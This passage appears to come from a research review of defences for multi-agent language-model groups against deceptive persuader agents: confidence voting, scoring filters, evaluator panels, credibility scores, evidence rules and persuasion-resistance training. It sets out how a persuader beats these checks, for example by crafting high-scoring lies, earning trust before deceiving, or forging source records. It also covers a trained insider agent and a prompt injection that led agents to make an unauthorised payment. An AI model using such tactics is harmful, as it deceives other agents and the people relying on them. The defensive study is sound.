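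The safety questions were harder. They test whether a model recognises that an alarming question, such as how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, is harmless. Only 17% to 31% of first answers were right, depending on the communication graph, and the group chose the right answer 20% to 40% of the time.

The version that reads internal activity did far better. Although one agent started right and six started wrong on every question, the group always chose the right answer. But it needs access to every agent's internal activity, which an operator wouldn't have for an outside agent. Zheng and colleagues also trained the classifier on answers labelled right or wrong, so it had learned to recognise when these particular models made mistakes. An agent that knows the right answer but argues for a different one might show quite different internal activity, and the study included no such agent.

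Neither version disproves the classical bound. Anand and Pappas point out that exceeding the bound means some attacker could defeat the group, but a weaker attacker may still fail.

A single persuader can defeat the version with reported confidence. Suppose six honest agents support the right answer with a confidence of 0.9, and a persuader supports a wrong one with a confidence of 1.0. If they can all read each other, every honest agent sees a neighbour more confident than itself and adopts the wrong answer in the second step, which makes the group unanimous.

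The persuader would win even without that step, because its answer has an average confidence of 1.0 and the right answer has an average of 0.9. The right answer's six supporters don't help it, since the number of supporters only breaks ties. If the rule summed confidences instead, and agents didn't switch beforehand, the right answer would win by 5.4 to 1.

### Scoring other agents' answers

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, replace the sender's confidence with a receiver-side score, which the agent reading an answer works out for itself. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), starts with each agent answering the question and scoring its own answer from 0 to 1. The agents then repeat four steps, six times in the experiments:

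1. Each agent sends its current answer to its neighbours, the agents it is connected to.
2. Each agent scores the answers it receives, ignoring anything the senders claim about their own reliability.
3. It looks at the neighbours that scored below its own answer and discards the lowest-scoring ones, up to a maximum of F.
4. It revises its answer after reading the remaining answers, listed from the highest score to the lowest. Its instructions are to prefer high-scoring answers but keep its own if it believes that is correct.

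Here F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that the designer expects any agent to have, including both hostile agents and honest ones that make mistakes. The scoring requires extra model calls. With seven agents and six rounds, SAC needs 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 calls per question, compared with seven for a vote without discussion.

Discarding neighbours can also break up the group. If two clusters of agents are joined by a single link and the agents at either end discard each other, the clusters can no longer exchange answers and may settle on different ones. Lee and colleagues therefore require a communication graph that is (F + 1)-robust, meaning that for any two sets with no agents in common, at least one set contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own set. That agent still has an outside neighbour after discarding F of them. They show that at least one agent's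 answers can then still reach all the others, directly or through other agents. When all seven agents are connected to each other, the graph meets this condition for F up to 3.

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT when attackers claimed a confidence of 1.0. Most tests used four strong honest agents, two weak honest agents and one hostile agent. The last row of the table is for four honest agents and three hostile ones. The figures are the average accuracy of all seven agents before and after discussion, with every agent connected to every other.

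| Questions | Strong honest agents | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (30 questions) | GPT-5 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| Competition maths (100 questions) | GPT-4o-mini | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | Qwen3-4B | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| Harder maths (AIME 2025) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| Harder maths (HMMT-25) | GPT-5.6-sol | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

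The averages look low because they include the hostile agents. On the common-sense questions, the six honest agents' final answers were about 81% correct under SAC and 17% under CP-WBFT.

SAC mostly kept the honest agents as accurate as they had been at the start, but it is less clear whether the discussion was worthwhile. On HMMT-25, all four GPT-5.6-sol agents began with every answer right, so an initial majority vote would have scored 100%. After six rounds of SAC, the vote scored 93.3%, so the group would have done better without any discussion. On MATH-500, however, the strong agents improved from 68% to 72% and the weak ones from 42% to 55%.

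The attack was also crude, since the hostile agent sent an answer that a weak model had given to an unrelated question. An honest agent could easily give such an answer a low score, and CP-WBFT failed only because it relied on the confidence attached to the answer. Lee and colleagues list testing only one type of attack among their limitations. The revision instructions also call for an answer with no argument, so the hostile agent had no chance to persuade anyone.

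### How a persuasive lie passes the filter

A receiver-side score stops the persuader from vouching for itself, but the persuader still writes the text that the receiver scores. In this table, which uses invented scores, an agent with three honest neighbours and one persuader gives its own correct answer 0.7, with F set to 1.

| Neighbour | Score if the lie is crude | Score if the lie is persuasive |
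|---|---|---|
| Honest agent A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Honest agent B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Honest agent C | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Persuader | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Discarded | Persuader | Honest agent C |

The filter is meant to weaken the persuader, and it does so when the lie is crude. But when the lie is persuasive, the agent discards an honest neighbour, and the lie stands out at the top of the list with the highest score. The agent is then instructed to prefer answers with high scores.

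Unsure agents get even less protection. If this agent had given its own answer 0.5, it would have had no neighbour to discard when faced with the persuasive lie, because all four score higher. Lee and colleagues note that an overconfident agent, sure of a wrong answer, may instead give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong.

Lee and colleagues prove that if no agent has more than F unreliable neighbours, every answer that a reliable agent keeps after filtering scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This guarantee holds in the example, but it excludes only answers that score below every reliable agent's answer. The lie scores 0.90 and the lowest honest answer scores 0.60, so the agent may still keep the lie.

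The scores should be most accurate when an agent can check an answer by solving the problem itself. Lee and colleagues instruct the agent to solve the problem first, but also to reply with a single number, so a model without hidden reasoning has nowhere to work through it. Better instructions might make the filter harder to fool. But a persuader that has practised on the same honest agents is a tougher opponent than any in these tests, and Ju, Sun and colleagues report that their trained insider remained effective against existing Byzantine defences.

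### A separate panel of evaluators

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which a separate panel scores the answers. Worker agents answer the question without communicating, so a dishonest worker can't change the others' answers. Evaluator agents then give every answer five scores, each out of 20, that cover faults such as invented facts and bad logic. The system combines the evaluators' scores and chooses the answer with the highest combined score.

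Some evaluators may be dishonest too, so the system combines the marks with a geometric median. Each evaluator's five marks define a point in five dimensions, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the evaluators' points. With only one mark per evaluator, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 80, 85 and 90 and two dishonest ones give it 0, the average is 51 but the median is 80.

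Jo and Park tested this with ten workers, one of them dishonest, and eight honest evaluators. The system chose a correct answer with up to six dishonest evaluators. With seven, it chose the dishonest worker's answer, although the honest evaluators still outnumbered the dishonest ones by eight to seven. A geometric median is easier to move when the two sides are nearly equal in number and the honest marks are spread out. The honest marks were spread out in this test, with totals for one answer ranging from 17 to 94.

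The honest evaluators also made mistakes. In one example from the same test, the winning answer was correct and scored 88.2, but an incorrect answer from an honest worker scored 83.0, ahead of two correct answers that scored 80.4 and 55.6. The dishonest worker's answer scored only 28.5, but it contained advertisements and randomly altered numbers, which made it easy to spot.

A panel like this protects a group against evaluators that lie about what they think, but much less against a good argument for a wrong answer that persuades honest ones. If such an argument convinces five of the eight, the median moves with them.

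Jo and Park report that the system got 71 of 100 general knowledge questions right, compared with 64 and 50 for two systems in which agents vote on a leader's proposal. They estimated those two scores by assuming that the leader would propose a middling answer, rather than by running the systems.

### Trust earned from past answers

Scores based on an agent's record have the advantage that one persuasive message can't change them much. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start every agent with a credibility of 0.5. After each question, the group receives a reward r between −1 and 1 for its final answer, and the system estimates how much each agent contributed to that answer. It then updates the agent's credibility T:

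$$T_{\text{new}} = T_{\text{old}}\,(1 + \eta\, c\, r)$$

Here c is the agent's contribution and η sets how fast credibility changes. Agents with more credibility have more influence on the group's answer to the next question.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested groups of five in which three agents inserted subtle errors. Even though the honest agents were in the minority, credibility scores raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B groups on grade-school maths from 65% to 75.5%, and they helped in nearly all of the other tests. But the system needs a way to tell good final answers from bad ones. Here a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, judged the answers, so part of the protection comes from that model's knowledge.

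The adversaries also inserted errors from the start, which gave the scores plenty to work with. A patient persuader would earn trust first. Suppose that ηc is 0.05 and the persuader helps the group to fourteen good answers, each with a reward of 1. Its credibility rises to

$$0.5 \times 1.05^{14} \approx 0.99$$

The persuader then talks the group into a wrong answer and receives a reward of −1. Its credibility falls only to 0.94, so it still has almost twice the weight of an honest agent that has just joined. It can mislead the group fourteen times before its credibility drops below the 0.5 it started with, and it needs to do so only once if it cares about a single important decision. If the judge misses the error, the persuader's credibility rises instead.

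Trust scores backfired in Abedini and colleagues' experiment when a persuader earned a good score first, but the honest agents had instructions to follow whichever peer they trusted most. If all the agents earn trust at the same rate, a weighted vote gives a persuader no more power than a plain vote. The persuader gains an advantage when it has served longer than the others or has been more useful.

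Reputation can also give an agent the power to block decisions. In Jo and Park's Trusted MultiLLMN system, the group accepts a leader's answer once agents holding two-thirds of the total reputation support it. An agent that has built up more than a third of the total could block every answer.

Harsher penalties would let a trusted agent tell fewer lies before losing its credibility. If a wrong answer lowered credibility by three times as much as a right one raised it, the persuader in the example would drop below 0.5 after five lies instead of fourteen. But honest agents would receive the same penalties for their mistakes. If rewards depend on whether an agent's own answers are right, an agent that is right 70% of the time gains about 21% in credibility over ten questions under the original rule, but loses about 14% under the harsher one. An agent that has lost its credibility could also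 start again at 0.5 by rejoining under a new name, so the operator would have to control who can join.

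## Requiring evidence and checking it outside the conversation

A group can require every claim to meet a condition before anyone relies on it, instead of scoring agents. The weakest condition is that the speaker gives reasons, and a stronger one is that the speaker cites a source. The strongest is that the claim passes a check the speaker doesn't control, such as running code, using a calculator or proof checker, or looking up the answer in a source the agents can't edit.

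In the pipe problem, the adviser used 25 instead of 64 in the friction formula. If the leader asked for reasons or a source, the adviser could write a plausible derivation or name a textbook that nobody opens. A calculator would only confirm that 25 leads to 0.125 pascals. Looking up the formula in an engineering handbook would expose the error, because it checks the constant itself.

Asking for reasons can even help a persuader, because fluent reasons are persuasive. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the GPT-4o models gave up more of their right answers when a message included evidence for a wrong one. Citing a source helps only if the source is true. Becker and colleagues gave one of three GLM-4.7-Flash debaters a passage about a moral question. A false passage lowered the group's accuracy from 88% to 72%, while a true one made no clear difference (84%).

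### A critic that can run code

The clearest comparison of these conditions comes from *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), in which the critic is often mistaken but not hostile. One model planned how to clean up a data table, a second model criticised the plan, and the first then revised it. The results table shows the percentage of steps in the final plan that applied to a column that existed.

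| Arrangement | Claude 4 Sonnet | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 81.4 | 90.7 |
| No critic, but the planner can run code to check itself | 80.1 | not tested |
| Critic writes objections | 74.3 | 79.3 |
| Critic can run code on the data | 81.7 | 93.0 |
| Critic can run code, and the planner accepts only objections that cite specific data | 86.7 | not tested |

The Claude planner accepted 95% of the written objections, and about half of the steps it added in response addressed problems that didn't exist. Requiring the critic to cite specific data lowered the acceptance rate to 60%. But without code, the best version of this requirement improved plans by only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance.

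The measure is narrow, since a short script could check column names without a critic. When Parmar and colleagues compared the cleaned tables cell by cell, Claude scored about 90% both with and without written criticism. With written objections, Claude also used about 14,000 tokens per task instead of 3,300, and DeepSeek R1 used seven times as many as it did alone.

Parmar and colleagues also give a rule for when a critic helps. Let g be the share of the planner's work that is already right, c the chance that the critic judges an item correctly, and r the chance that the planner fixes an error once the critic has found it. If the planner always follows the critic, criticism helps when

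$$(1-g)\,c\,r > g\,(1-c)$$

The left side is the share of items that criticism repairs, and the right side is the share it spoils. If 80% of the work is right and the planner fixes half of the errors the critic finds, the critic must judge correctly at least 89% of the time. A hostile critic would deliberately judge less accurately than that. Running code can make an honest critic more accurate, but the critics in these tests chose what code to run, so a hostile one could still pick a misleading query.

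### Search and tools in groups under attack

In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five GPT-4o debaters a document search and other tools, and made up to three of the debaters hostile. After one round of revision, an orchestrator read the debaters' answers and evidence and made the final decision.

When three hostile agents defended the same wrong answer, the group got wrong 28% of the questions it had answered correctly without an attack. The figure was 7% for groups running on GPT-5 and 3% for GPT-6 Astra. With one hostile GPT-4o agent, it was 15% in one version of the attack and 8% in another. Those versions differed mainly in whether hostile agents shared a target answer, which shouldn't matter when there is only one hostile agent, so the gap shows how noisy the results are. Each figure is based on only about 53 questions.

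Honest agents that started with the right answer rarely gave it up (at most 3.3% of the time). Their access to evidence may explain this, but Liu and colleagues didn't run the same debates without it, and Amayuelas and colleagues' honest GPT-4o agents also held firm without any tools.

In another test, the attackers planted forged documents in the collections that three of the five agents searched. The attack succeeded 74% as often as the same attack on a single agent. Some of the reduction must come from the two agents whose documents were clean.

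Tools also let attackers cause new kinds of harm. In one case, the user had authorised only a change of address, but hidden text in a shared file directed the agents to a bill. An agent working alone read the bill and didn't pay it. In the debate, two of the five agents at first recommended paying. After discussion all five did, and the orchestrator sent the money.

Checking answers against a protected source gave the largest improvement. In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025) had four assistants give a "doctor" agent the same wrong recommendation, such as the antihistamine hydroxyzine for high blood pressure. The doctor prescribed correctly for one of 50 questions. When a verifier compared each prescription with clinical guidelines and overrode any that differed, all 50 were right.

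The verifier was bound to get that perfect score if it read the guidelines correctly, because the same guidelines defined the right answers. The doctor scored 2% partly because the marking counted the right drug at a slightly wrong dose as a failure. Since all four assistants colluded, the experiment doesn't show how much a lookup would help against a single persuader.

### Which claims enter shared memory

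A group might also require evidence before admitting a claim to shared memory. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared such rules in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. Six agents worked for six rounds with invented facts, such as whom a county board had appointed as its head. In each round, they read their assigned sources and the shared memory, then proposed claims, which a rule admitted or held back. At the end, another agent answered a question using only the memory. No agent had instructions to deceive, and the false claims came from the sources.

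The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 agents, in per cent. The last column covers only scenarios that contained a true answer.

| The rule admits a claim if | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Final answer false | Final answer true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone proposes it | 100 | 100 | 44 | 73 |
| Agreement: a cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it | 67 | 53 | 41 | 62 |
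| Consistency: it fits its sources and the existing memory | 100 | about 67 | 45 | 62 |
| Independence: two sources support it, counting near-copies as one | 25 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Judgement: a model approves it | 47 | 44 | 19 | 40 |
| Authority: a recent official source supports it and nothing contradicts it | 12 | 35 | 6 | 60 |

The consistency rule admitted every false claim because each came with a supporting source. The independence rule held back a larger share of true claims than of false ones. The authority rule worked best, with false answers staying at 6–9% for all four models tested, but it depends on having an official source. It led to the right answer 90% of the time in two types of scenario and never in a third.

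Li and colleagues then gave an agent a false claim from two sources, one copied from the other. This table shows the percentage of final answers that were false, averaged over the four models.

| Rule | Word-for-word copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 88 | 85 | 78 |
| Judgement | 63 | 67 | 73 |
| Independence | 0 | 68 | 75 |
| Authority | 0 | 0 | 70 |

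The software treats the two reports as independent because they arrive under different names and it can only compare their wording, so it doesn't recognize a reworded copy. The agents also had instructions to declare any memory entry that a claim relied on, but in the main scenarios the Qwen agents declared none for any of their 78 claims.

A version of the independence rule that was given a perfect record of who had copied whom, which no real system would have, rejected all three kinds of copy. But it still admitted a false claim 95% of the time when two independent sources made it, because independent sources can both be wrong.

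When memory held a false claim and no true one, the final agent repeated the false claim 97–99% of the time, because its instructions described the memory as vetted and told it to use nothing else. When memory also held one true claim, the agent gave the false answer alone 15% of the time, though this figure comes from a single type of scenario. None of the rules withdrew claims, so the false ones stayed in memory.

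Better rules may be possible. On 400 test cases built from public fact-checking data, two small trained classifiers chose the right action about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the best fixed rule. But the classifiers needed a map of all the evidence for each claim, which the rules in the live groups didn't have.

### Counting independent sources

Suppose four agents report that a supplier has gone bankrupt.

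| Agent | What it read | Where the information began |
|---|---|---|
| A | A blog post | The blog post |
| B | A news story that rewrites the blog post | The blog post |
| C | B's note in shared memory | The blog post |
| D | A court record | The court record |

Four agents but only two sources support the claim. Software that merges reports with similar wording would probably merge B's with C's but miss the link to A, and so count three sources.

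The difference matters for how sure the group should be. Suppose the claim had a 20% chance of being true beforehand, which is odds of 1 to 4, and an independent report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. With k independent reports, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 4^k$$

Two reports give odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, while four would give 64 to 1, or 98%. A group that counts agents instead of sources would therefore be almost certain when it should still have serious doubts. If D dropped out, the other three agents would still agree, but the claim would have only a 50% chance of being true.

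Discussion can't give a group a source that none of its members has. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) makes this point about panels of identical models that all read the same documents.

### Keeping a record of why beliefs change

In October 2026 a different team proposed a system that traces shared origins and limits how far each message can change an agent's position. Zhuoyun Li, Boxuan Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, store each belief with its strength, the agent's uncertainty about it and the evidence behind it. An update has three stages:

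1. A model reads the incoming message and proposes a change, listing the evidence for it.
2. Software checks where the evidence came from and whether several sources share one origin.
3. The system accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for checking or rejects it, and records why.

If the evidence is good enough to consider, the most that a belief's strength can change is

$$B = \eta\, Q\,(1-u)(1-r)$$

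Here Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the agent's uncertainty about the claim, and r is how much the message relies on pressure, such as urgency or repetition. All three range from 0 to 1, and η sets the overall scale. When η is 1 and u is 0.2, a calm message with good evidence (Q = 0.9, r = 0) can change the belief by up to 0.72, while an urgent message with weak evidence (Q = 0.2, r = 0.7) changes it by less than 0.05.

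Under this formula, a less certain agent can learn less from good evidence. At u = 0.9, even the calm message could change the agent's belief by only 0.09. An unsure agent should normally change its belief more than a confident one.

In the main test, a GPT-4o mini agent received misleading updates over four rounds. Some came from one source under several names, and others pushed a claim a little further each time. On its own, the agent accepted 74 of 240 harmful updates. A list of trusted sources reduced this to 24 and the full system to none, without blocking any of the 219 legitimate updates that the agent had accepted. When the researchers removed the checks for shared origins and accumulated change, the agent again accepted 74.

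These attacks closely matched the faults the system looks for, so the perfect score may not carry over to other attacks. In a second test, the system blocked all 400 attempts to make an agent choose a harmful tool, but so did a simple list of approved tools. In a third test, on misleading replies to requests with images, the system cut harmful replies from 68% to 8% and blocked 2.5% of harmless ones.

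All three tests protected a single agent rather than a debating group. Zhuoyun Li and colleagues leave three problems to future work: forged records of origin, corrupted registries and the overhead of the checks. Forged records matter most here, because a persuader could use them to make one source look like two and so defeat the check for shared origins.

### What a persuader can still do

A persuader may write the source itself, as one did in Yu and colleagues' experiment by publishing articles for the other agents to find. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) points out that fact-checking agents rely on web searches and databases that attackers can manipulate. *Debating Truth* (2025), which has agents argue over the evidence for a claim, leaves heavily polluted evidence to future research. In November 2026, Huang, Liang and colleagues reported in *Debate to Deceive*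 that attackers can use a debate between models to produce misleading evidence that fools fact-checkers and gets past most defences.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) proposes assigning a separate agent to each document to expose disagreements between them. But if a persuader had published five of the documents, five agents would argue for its position.

A persuader can also mislead with true facts. It might report a supplier's three late deliveries and leave out two hundred that came on time. Checking its claims would confirm all of them. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) reports that a single true statement can mislead an agent. An honest agent can find the missing facts only if it does its own search. *Tool-MAD* (2026) lets debaters look for new evidence as they argue, and it checked facts better than other debate systems.

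Some claims, such as forecasts and judgements about what a group should do, can't be checked by looking up an answer. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one agent tried to win another's approval. It succeeded in 40–44% of conversations in which it made a false claim and 27% of those in which it didn't, though the gap was small in one setting. It also made unverifiable assertions, which the researchers didn't count as false. A rule that rejected only disproved claims would let these assertions through, but rejecting every unproved claim would also stop honest agents from offering a judgement.

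A badly chosen check can fail even on a question with a right answer. Parmar and colleagues asked models to fill in missing values in a table, and one critic's checklist included whether each value already appeared there. The critic rejected 66% of the valid answers, because a missing value is by definition not in the table.

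## Training models to resist bad arguments and accept good ones

Filters, critics and evidence rules are meant to protect agents that are easy to persuade. Developers can also train the agents themselves to respond better to arguments. Two of the four possible outcomes are errors: the agent accepts a bad argument or rejects a good one.

| Agent's first answer | Argument it reads | Final answer if it holds firm | Final answer if it gives way |
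|---|---|---|---|
| Right | False | Right | Wrong |
| Wrong | True | Wrong | Right |

A persuader cannot mislead an agent that never changes its answer, but honest agents cannot correct its mistakes either, so discussion with the group never makes it more accurate.

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, give a formula for the trade-off. If p is the share of first answers that are right, c the correction rate and m the misleading rate, discussion changes accuracy by

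$$(1-p)\,c - p\,m$$

Resistance to bad arguments matters more for agents that are already accurate, because they have more right answers to lose. In the earlier example, an agent corrects 70% of its wrong answers and abandons 20% of its right ones. At those rates, an agent that starts with 60% of its answers right gains 16 percentage points, while one that starts with 90% right loses 11.

Training only for resistance can leave a model nearly unable to update on evidence. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to keep its answer when a user pushed back without evidence. Before training, the model kept its answer 28% of the time under such pressure and updated correctly on real evidence 88% of the time. After training, it resisted all such pressure, even when the wording differed from the training examples, but updated on evidence only 1% of the time. Some developers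 still train only for resistance. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a reward for keeping a consistent stance on topics the model strongly supports or opposes.

### Persuasion-balanced training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, train for both aims at once. Their method takes its examples from discussions between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

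1. The models answer a trivia question separately and then discuss it, for at most four turns in total.
2. At each turn, a model writes several alternative replies under different instructions. As a persuader it appeals to logic, emotion or credibility, and as a listener it is either accepting or resistant. Each reply starts a new branch, so one question produces a tree of possible conversations. A branch ends when the models agree.
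3. Each reply earns a point if its answer is right, plus the points of every reply that follows from it.
4. When two alternative replies to the same message give different answers, the one with more points becomes the preferred reply in a pair for preference training.

Some pairs teach the model to keep a right answer, and others teach it to give up a wrong one. The first kind was more common, so the researchers discarded some of those pairs to balance the two.

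Counting later replies in a reply's score gives credit to "I disagree" if it leads to right answers. Taken literally, the rule can also reward stubbornness. A model that accepts the right answer ends the branch and earns one point, but a model that wrongly rejects it earns three points if the other model responds with three right answers.

The researchers tested the trained models on new trivia discussions, half with a false argument against a right answer and half with a true argument against a wrong one. The table shows the percentages of right answers the models kept and wrong answers they corrected, averaged over three training runs.

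| Training | Mistral-7B: kept / corrected | Llama-3.1-8B: kept / corrected | Llama-3.1-70B: kept / corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 / 66 | 27 / 59 | 55 / 62 |
| Acceptance only | 21 / 63 | 28 / 57 | 42 / 66 |
| Resistance only | 65 / 22 | 55 / 19 | 51 / 14 |
| Both | 53 / 59 | 62 / 60 | 80 / 69 |

Balanced training gave the best overall result for all three models, and it improved the 70-billion-parameter model even though the training examples came from much smaller models. Resistance training didn't make the 70-billion-parameter model better at keeping right answers, because in some runs it learned to refuse to answer. In another test, where a user challenged the 70-billion-parameter model with "Are you sure?", accuracy fell from 73% to 40% without training but stayed at 73% with balanced training.

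Stengel-Eskin and colleagues predicted with 96% accuracy whether the balanced Llama-3.1-8B would switch answers, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other agent sounded made no significant difference. The trained model therefore seems to choose the answer that is more plausible given its existing knowledge. That would help little with claims outside that knowledge, such as those about the invented products in Yu and colleagues' experiment, and it could make the model less likely to accept a surprising truth.

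### Trained models in a team

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also paired the 70-billion-parameter Llama with the untrained 8-billion-parameter one. When neither had the training, the pair scored 8.7 points lower on trivia if the stronger model went first than if the weaker one did. Both gave their first answers separately, so the model that went first was also the first to read the other's answer and reconsider. When the stronger model was in that position, it often switched to the weaker model's answer.

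Balanced training for the stronger model removed most of this effect. On common-sense questions, which weren't part of the training, the untrained pair scored 78.5% with the weaker model first and 73.2% with the stronger model first. Training the stronger model changed these scores to 77.7% and 78.5%. Neither agent was trying to deceive the other, so the results only show protection against honest mistakes.

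### When stubbornness scores better

Tan and colleagues extended balanced training to professional knowledge and safety questions. They chose Llama-3.1-8B, which had given up nearly all its right answers in their earlier tests. GPT-4o-mini wrote ideal replies that refuted false arguments and accepted true ones, and preference training taught Llama to favour these over its own replies. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers corrected by true arguments and the percentage of right answers overturned by false ones.

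| Training | Knowledge: corrected | Knowledge: misled | Safety: corrected | Safety: misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 97 | 72 | 94 |
| None, but told to be cautious | 99 | 95 | 87 | 81 |
| Resistance only | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 89 | 74 | 70 | 14 |

Balanced training worked well on safety questions, but on knowledge questions the model still gave up three-quarters of its right answers. It had answered only 37% of the knowledge questions correctly to begin with, so it may not have known enough to tell good arguments from bad ones.

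The value of balanced training also depends on how many of the arguments an agent meets are false. On an even mix of true and false arguments about knowledge questions, the balanced model would average 52%, barely above the untrained model's 50%. The model trained only to resist would average 40%, but it would overtake the balanced model if more than about two-thirds of the arguments were false.

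On safety questions, the stubborn model would do better even with an equal mix, getting 90% right against the other model's 87%. The training had also taught both models to choose safe answers, so they started with about 90% right and had few mistakes to correct. An agent may therefore do better to ignore other agents' arguments if it is already very accurate or if most of those arguments come from attackers.

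### Models that training barely changed

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* tests a simpler remedy on six models. For each model, the researchers collected cases in which it had given up a right answer, and used 400 of them to train it to identify the rhetorical tactic and resist. They compared this training with an instruction to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments". The table shows the percentage of test questions on which persuasion did not overturn a right answer.

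| Model | No defence | Instruction | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

Training hardly helped the two Llama models or the smaller Qwen, and adding a sentence to the Llama models' instructions worked considerably better. The reason is unclear. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the others by adjusting only a small set of added weights, but that difference can't explain why Mistral-7B improved so much more than the Llama models, which were trained the same way.

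Asking the trained models to state their confidence made some of them easier to persuade again. Mistral-7B fell from 79% to 51% and Qwen2.5-72B from 63% to 34%, while GPT-4o-mini stayed at 99%. A group that weights votes by self-reported confidence could therefore make some of its members more vulnerable to persuasion.

The tests measured resistance only. GPT-4o-mini's 98.6% might reflect good judgement, or it might reflect the kind of stubbornness that Yang and Yeung found.

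### Rewarding the final answer

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward a model for ending with the right answer, and let it learn when to listen to others. Song and colleagues tried this with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in simulated quizzes, where scripted peers agreed or disagreed with the model. Training the models to imitate correct replies raised the share of wrong answers they corrected by 6.6 percentage points, but lowered the share of right answers they kept by 16.3 points. Reinforcement learning brought the share of right answers kept back to within a point of the untrained level and preserved some of the improvement in corrections.

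Even so, seeing their peers' answers lowered the accuracy of the models in the best version from 65.6% to 60.7%. The scripted peers were often wrong by design, which makes this setting harder than an ordinary debate. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that in honest debates, including peers' replies in the training input improved agents' final accuracy in seven of eight cases.

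*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) trains a model with a reward that separately scores resisting pressure and following the evidence in the input, among other things. This reduced one form of sycophancy by up to 17 points, including under kinds of pressure not used in training.

### Training against the insider

The strongest attack covered here is the insider that Ju, Sun and colleagues trained on its own group. They tested three filters against it, all adapted from defences against Byzantine agents, and then trained the honest agents to resist it. The table shows the honest agents' accuracy in per cent.

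| Defence | No attack | Insider | P-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 25.4 | 42.8 |
| Ignore the dissenting agent with the least support | 68.4 | 46.1 | not reported |
| Ignore an agent whose reply scores below one's own (SAC) | 68.3 | 36.8 | not reported |
| Ignore agents less confident than oneself (CP-WBFT) | 67.9 | 32.3 | not reported |
| Adversarial training | 71.3 | 68.8 | 68.1 |

The best filter recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. In the gathering game, two of the three filters made no difference to the insider's success.

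Adversarial training almost eliminated the damage in debates. Ju, Sun and colleagues ran an earlier version of the insider against the honest agents and recorded what each agent had read before every reply. They had the model write at least four new replies to each of these inputs. They labelled a reply good if its answer matched the one the same agent had given at the same point in a debate without an attacker, and bad otherwise. They then used preference training on about 5,700 pairs of good and bad replies to produce the hardened agents.

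The 68.8% figure probably overstates the protection, because the researchers did not retrain the insider against the hardened agents, and it still chose its drafts using a world model that imitated the agents before hardening. An attacker with access to new transcripts could update both the insider and its world model. The result for P-RL is more reassuring on this point. P-RL was never trained against these agents, before or after hardening, so outdated training can't explain its loss of influence. But it didn't adapt to the hardened agents either. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) trains attackers and defenders together because, it argues, safety training on fixed examples often fails against attackers that adapt.

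The labels may also reward stubbornness. They don't depend on whether an answer is right, and about 31% of the honest agents' final answers are wrong even without an attacker, so some of the "good" replies were probably wrong too. An agent can still be rewarded for changing its mind, because if honest peers would have corrected it in the debate without an attacker, the corrected answer counts as good. But in the attacked debates used for training, the insider always argued for a wrong answer. The agents could have learned to distrust anyone who confidently disagrees with them, including an honest agent who is the only one with the right answer.

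Ju, Sun and colleagues don't report whether the hardened agents still accept correct arguments. Without an attack, the agents' accuracy rose slightly after training, from 68.9% to 71.3%, but agents that ignored one another could score just as well if they gave better first answers. A direct test would replace the insider with an honest agent that alone has the right answer, and count how often the others adopt that answer.
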